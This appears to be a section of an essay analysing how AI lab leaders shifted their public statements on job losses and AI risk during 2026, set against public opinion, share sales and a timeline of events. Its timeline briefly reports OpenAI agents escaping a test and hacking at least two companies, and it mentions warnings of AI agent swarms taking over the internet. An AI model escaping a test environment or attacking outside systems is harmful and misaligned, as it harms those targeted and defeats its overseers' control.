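Leaders quickly changed their public statements about replacing workers, so this is a better case for seeing whether they adjust to their audience. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* collected many of the statements below in June 2026. A few weeks earlier, Rogelberg (2026) compared Altman's and Amodei's statements in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*.

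| Speaker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2023: "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" | 26 May 2026: "delighted to be wrong about this" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2026: if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and it expands |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Early 2026: AI will fully automate "most of those tasks" in office work within 12 to 18 months | June 2026: "that does not mean jobs" |
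| Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs | 2025: OpenAI should "be straight up" about who might lose work | 2026: some of the conversation is "not necessarily responsible" |

Some of these reversals are smaller than the headlines suggested. Suleyman really had said "tasks". When Altman told a podcast in June 2025 that a lot of jobs would go away, he added that people have always been good at finding new things to do. Amodei still hasn't ruled out "enduring job loss", according to Tech Brew. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that, in the same week Altman changed his position, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale".

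Altman did change his view, though. Fortune (2026) reported that in February he still expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years. By late May he was calling himself "pretty wrong" about the economic impact.

Several journalists connect the new tone with public hostility. Gizmodo argues that people dislike AI because they fear for their jobs, and that they had begun to block the data centres the companies need. The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) also links the decline in job warnings to worsening public opinion. The timing fits this explanation, since Altman acknowledged the backlash at an infrastructure conference in March, according to Fortune (2026), and publicly revised his forecast two months later. But both companies were also preparing to sell shares that spring, so it is hard to tell whether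 he was responding to the public or to investors.

He may also have been responding to the evidence. Rogelberg notes that the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stayed unemployed. David Autor, an economist at MIT, told the Journal that executives may have noticed that the labour market wasn't collapsing as soon as predicted, and may also have realised that it is bad business to say your product will destroy the economy. A survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also reported by the Journal, supports his first explanation. The share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Most chief executives don't sell AI and have less need to make it popular, so at least part of the change was probably sincere.

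Leaders may have both shaped public opinion and responded to it. Americans' fear for jobs grew sharply between April 2025 and March 2026, a period that began just before Amodei's starkest warning. The leaders then softened their tone. They may have helped frighten people and then tried to calm them, although layoffs would have frightened people too. Whatever the cause, fear grew during a year of hearing that machines would take people's jobs, which is weak evidence against the idea that people come to accept a loss because powerful men keep predicting it.

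Talk of AI replacing humanity did not soften as talk of job losses did. Suleyman played down the threat to jobs in June but warned of a rival "silicon species" in September. Amodei became more reassuring about work in May, but Ortutay reports that in September he warned that within a year AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the internet. Musk continued to predict that humans would lose control.

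A leader who wanted to please the public might well do what Suleyman and Amodei did, since most voters fear for jobs and want humans to keep control of AI. Musk's forecasts are harder to explain this way, because few voters want to hear that humans won't be in charge in ten years.

### Who moved first in 2026?

Perhaps everyone was reacting to the same news, rather than leading or following each other. The order of events helps somewhat in deciding whether that is so. Most of the dates below come from Axios, including its *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and Anthropic itself announced its draft filing.

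| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Claude Mythos model can find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades | Progress |
| 26 May | Altman says he was wrong about jobs | Leader's statement |
| 1 June | Anthropic files draft papers for a share sale | Money |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a mechanism to pause AI worldwide | Company warning |
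| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test and hacked at least two companies | Incident |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Staff |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the "need" to slow AI with the White House | Leader's statement |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and two members of Congress announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Progress, law |
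| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki publishes "An Alien Mind" | Leader's statement |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Staff |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | Money |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading | Money |

If leaders shape opinion, their statements should come first, and the people who hear them most should change their views most. If leaders adjust to their audience, opinion should change first. If leaders use warnings to promote the company, the warnings should cluster before a share sale and become less frequent once the company has the money. If everyone is reacting to events, leaders, staff and the public should all change their positions soon after an event, in no particular order.

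The last pattern, shared events, fits late July best. Staff published their statement a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, and Altman spoke the next day. He called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its own model training, a bigger commitment than a speech. But Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before the disclosure. Claude Mythos in April could explain that call instead, but the ease of finding another event is a weakness of the explanation. Something alarming happened in AI nearly every month of 2026, so almost any statement came soon after some event.

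Leaders also helped decide what employees asked for. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", so the statement wasn't an independent reaction by employees. The hacking probably explains why so many people signed that week, but it can't explain why they asked for an international mechanism, which Anthropic had proposed in June.

The public saw a need to slow AI down before some leaders did. At the start of June, before Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, nearly two thirds of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly. Another pollster found a similar share in late September, so the summer's warnings and incidents apparently didn't change public opinion much. On this subject, Altman seems to have been catching up with public opinion more than leading it.

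The evidence that leaders make these statements to promote their companies is mixed. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism three days after filing draft papers for its share sale, which looks suspicious. But SpaceX, which owns Musk's lab xAI, had already raised $75 billion in a June share sale, according to CBS News, when Musk made his unqualified forecasts in July and October. He still has reason to support the share price, but he wasn't seeking buyers for a new sale. Pachocki published his essay even though OpenAI may not sell shares until 2027, according to ABN AMRO's *The coming AI IPO wave*. A better test has just begun, now that Anthropic has raised its money. If its leaders warn much less often in 2027 while its models keep getting stronger, the promotion theory will look much more plausible.

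### Warning and building at the same time

People could learn things from the labs' behaviour that no leader says aloud. In *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, Stan (2026) noted that within a fortnight both companies had published warnings about the pace of AI, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed to go public.

A lab leader who says that AI could kill everyone, and then announces a new model, may weaken the injunctive norm against gambling with other people's lives, even if none of his listeners likes the idea of machine successors. Suppose an engineer tells you that a bridge may collapse and then drives his children across it. You might conclude that he is exaggerating, or you might believe him and conclude that sensible people take this sort of risk. The second reaction would be normalisation, even though everything he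 said was a warning.

Some evidence from finance supports this. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a spoof risk factor in which a company offered "no guarantee" that its products wouldn't cause the collapse of civilisation. About six weeks later, Anthropic published a similar, real one, alongside the risk of failing to keep key staff. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert, told Axios that he was far more worried about failures with "real financial consequences" than about AI ending humanity.

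But investors are an unusual audience, because their job is to price what they can, and nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end. Malek may privately be as frightened as anyone. The public's fear hasn't obviously faded either, though labs have been issuing warnings while continuing to build since at least 2023. Many people may have decided that the leaders are exaggerating the risk of extinction, in which case they haven't come to tolerate the danger, because they don't believe in it.

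An experiment could distinguish discounting a leader's warning from normalising the risk. One group would read the warning alone, and another would also read that the leader's company is still building. Both groups would then say how likely the disaster is and whether it is acceptable for a company to run the risk. If the second group thought the disaster less likely but found the risk no more acceptable, they would be discounting the warning. If they thought the disaster just as likely but objected less, they would be normalising the risk.

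The opposing view is that leaders' warnings made resistance possible. In Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, the writer says founders told the public their product could replace people or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. At the labs, an engineer who worries about losing control can cite her company's chief scientist. "Pacing the Frontier" relies on the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Without that admission, the signatories would have been asking Washington to prepare for something their employers denied.

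Governments have responded to disclosures too. Axios credits the news about Claude Mythos with jolting the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. But that news showed what a model could do, and it might have had the same effect without any talk of extinction. It also didn't persuade everyone in the administration to support a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't.

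The effect of the warnings also depends on how the companies respond to the legislation that follows. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, made a familiar complaint on X that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. As an example, he said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.
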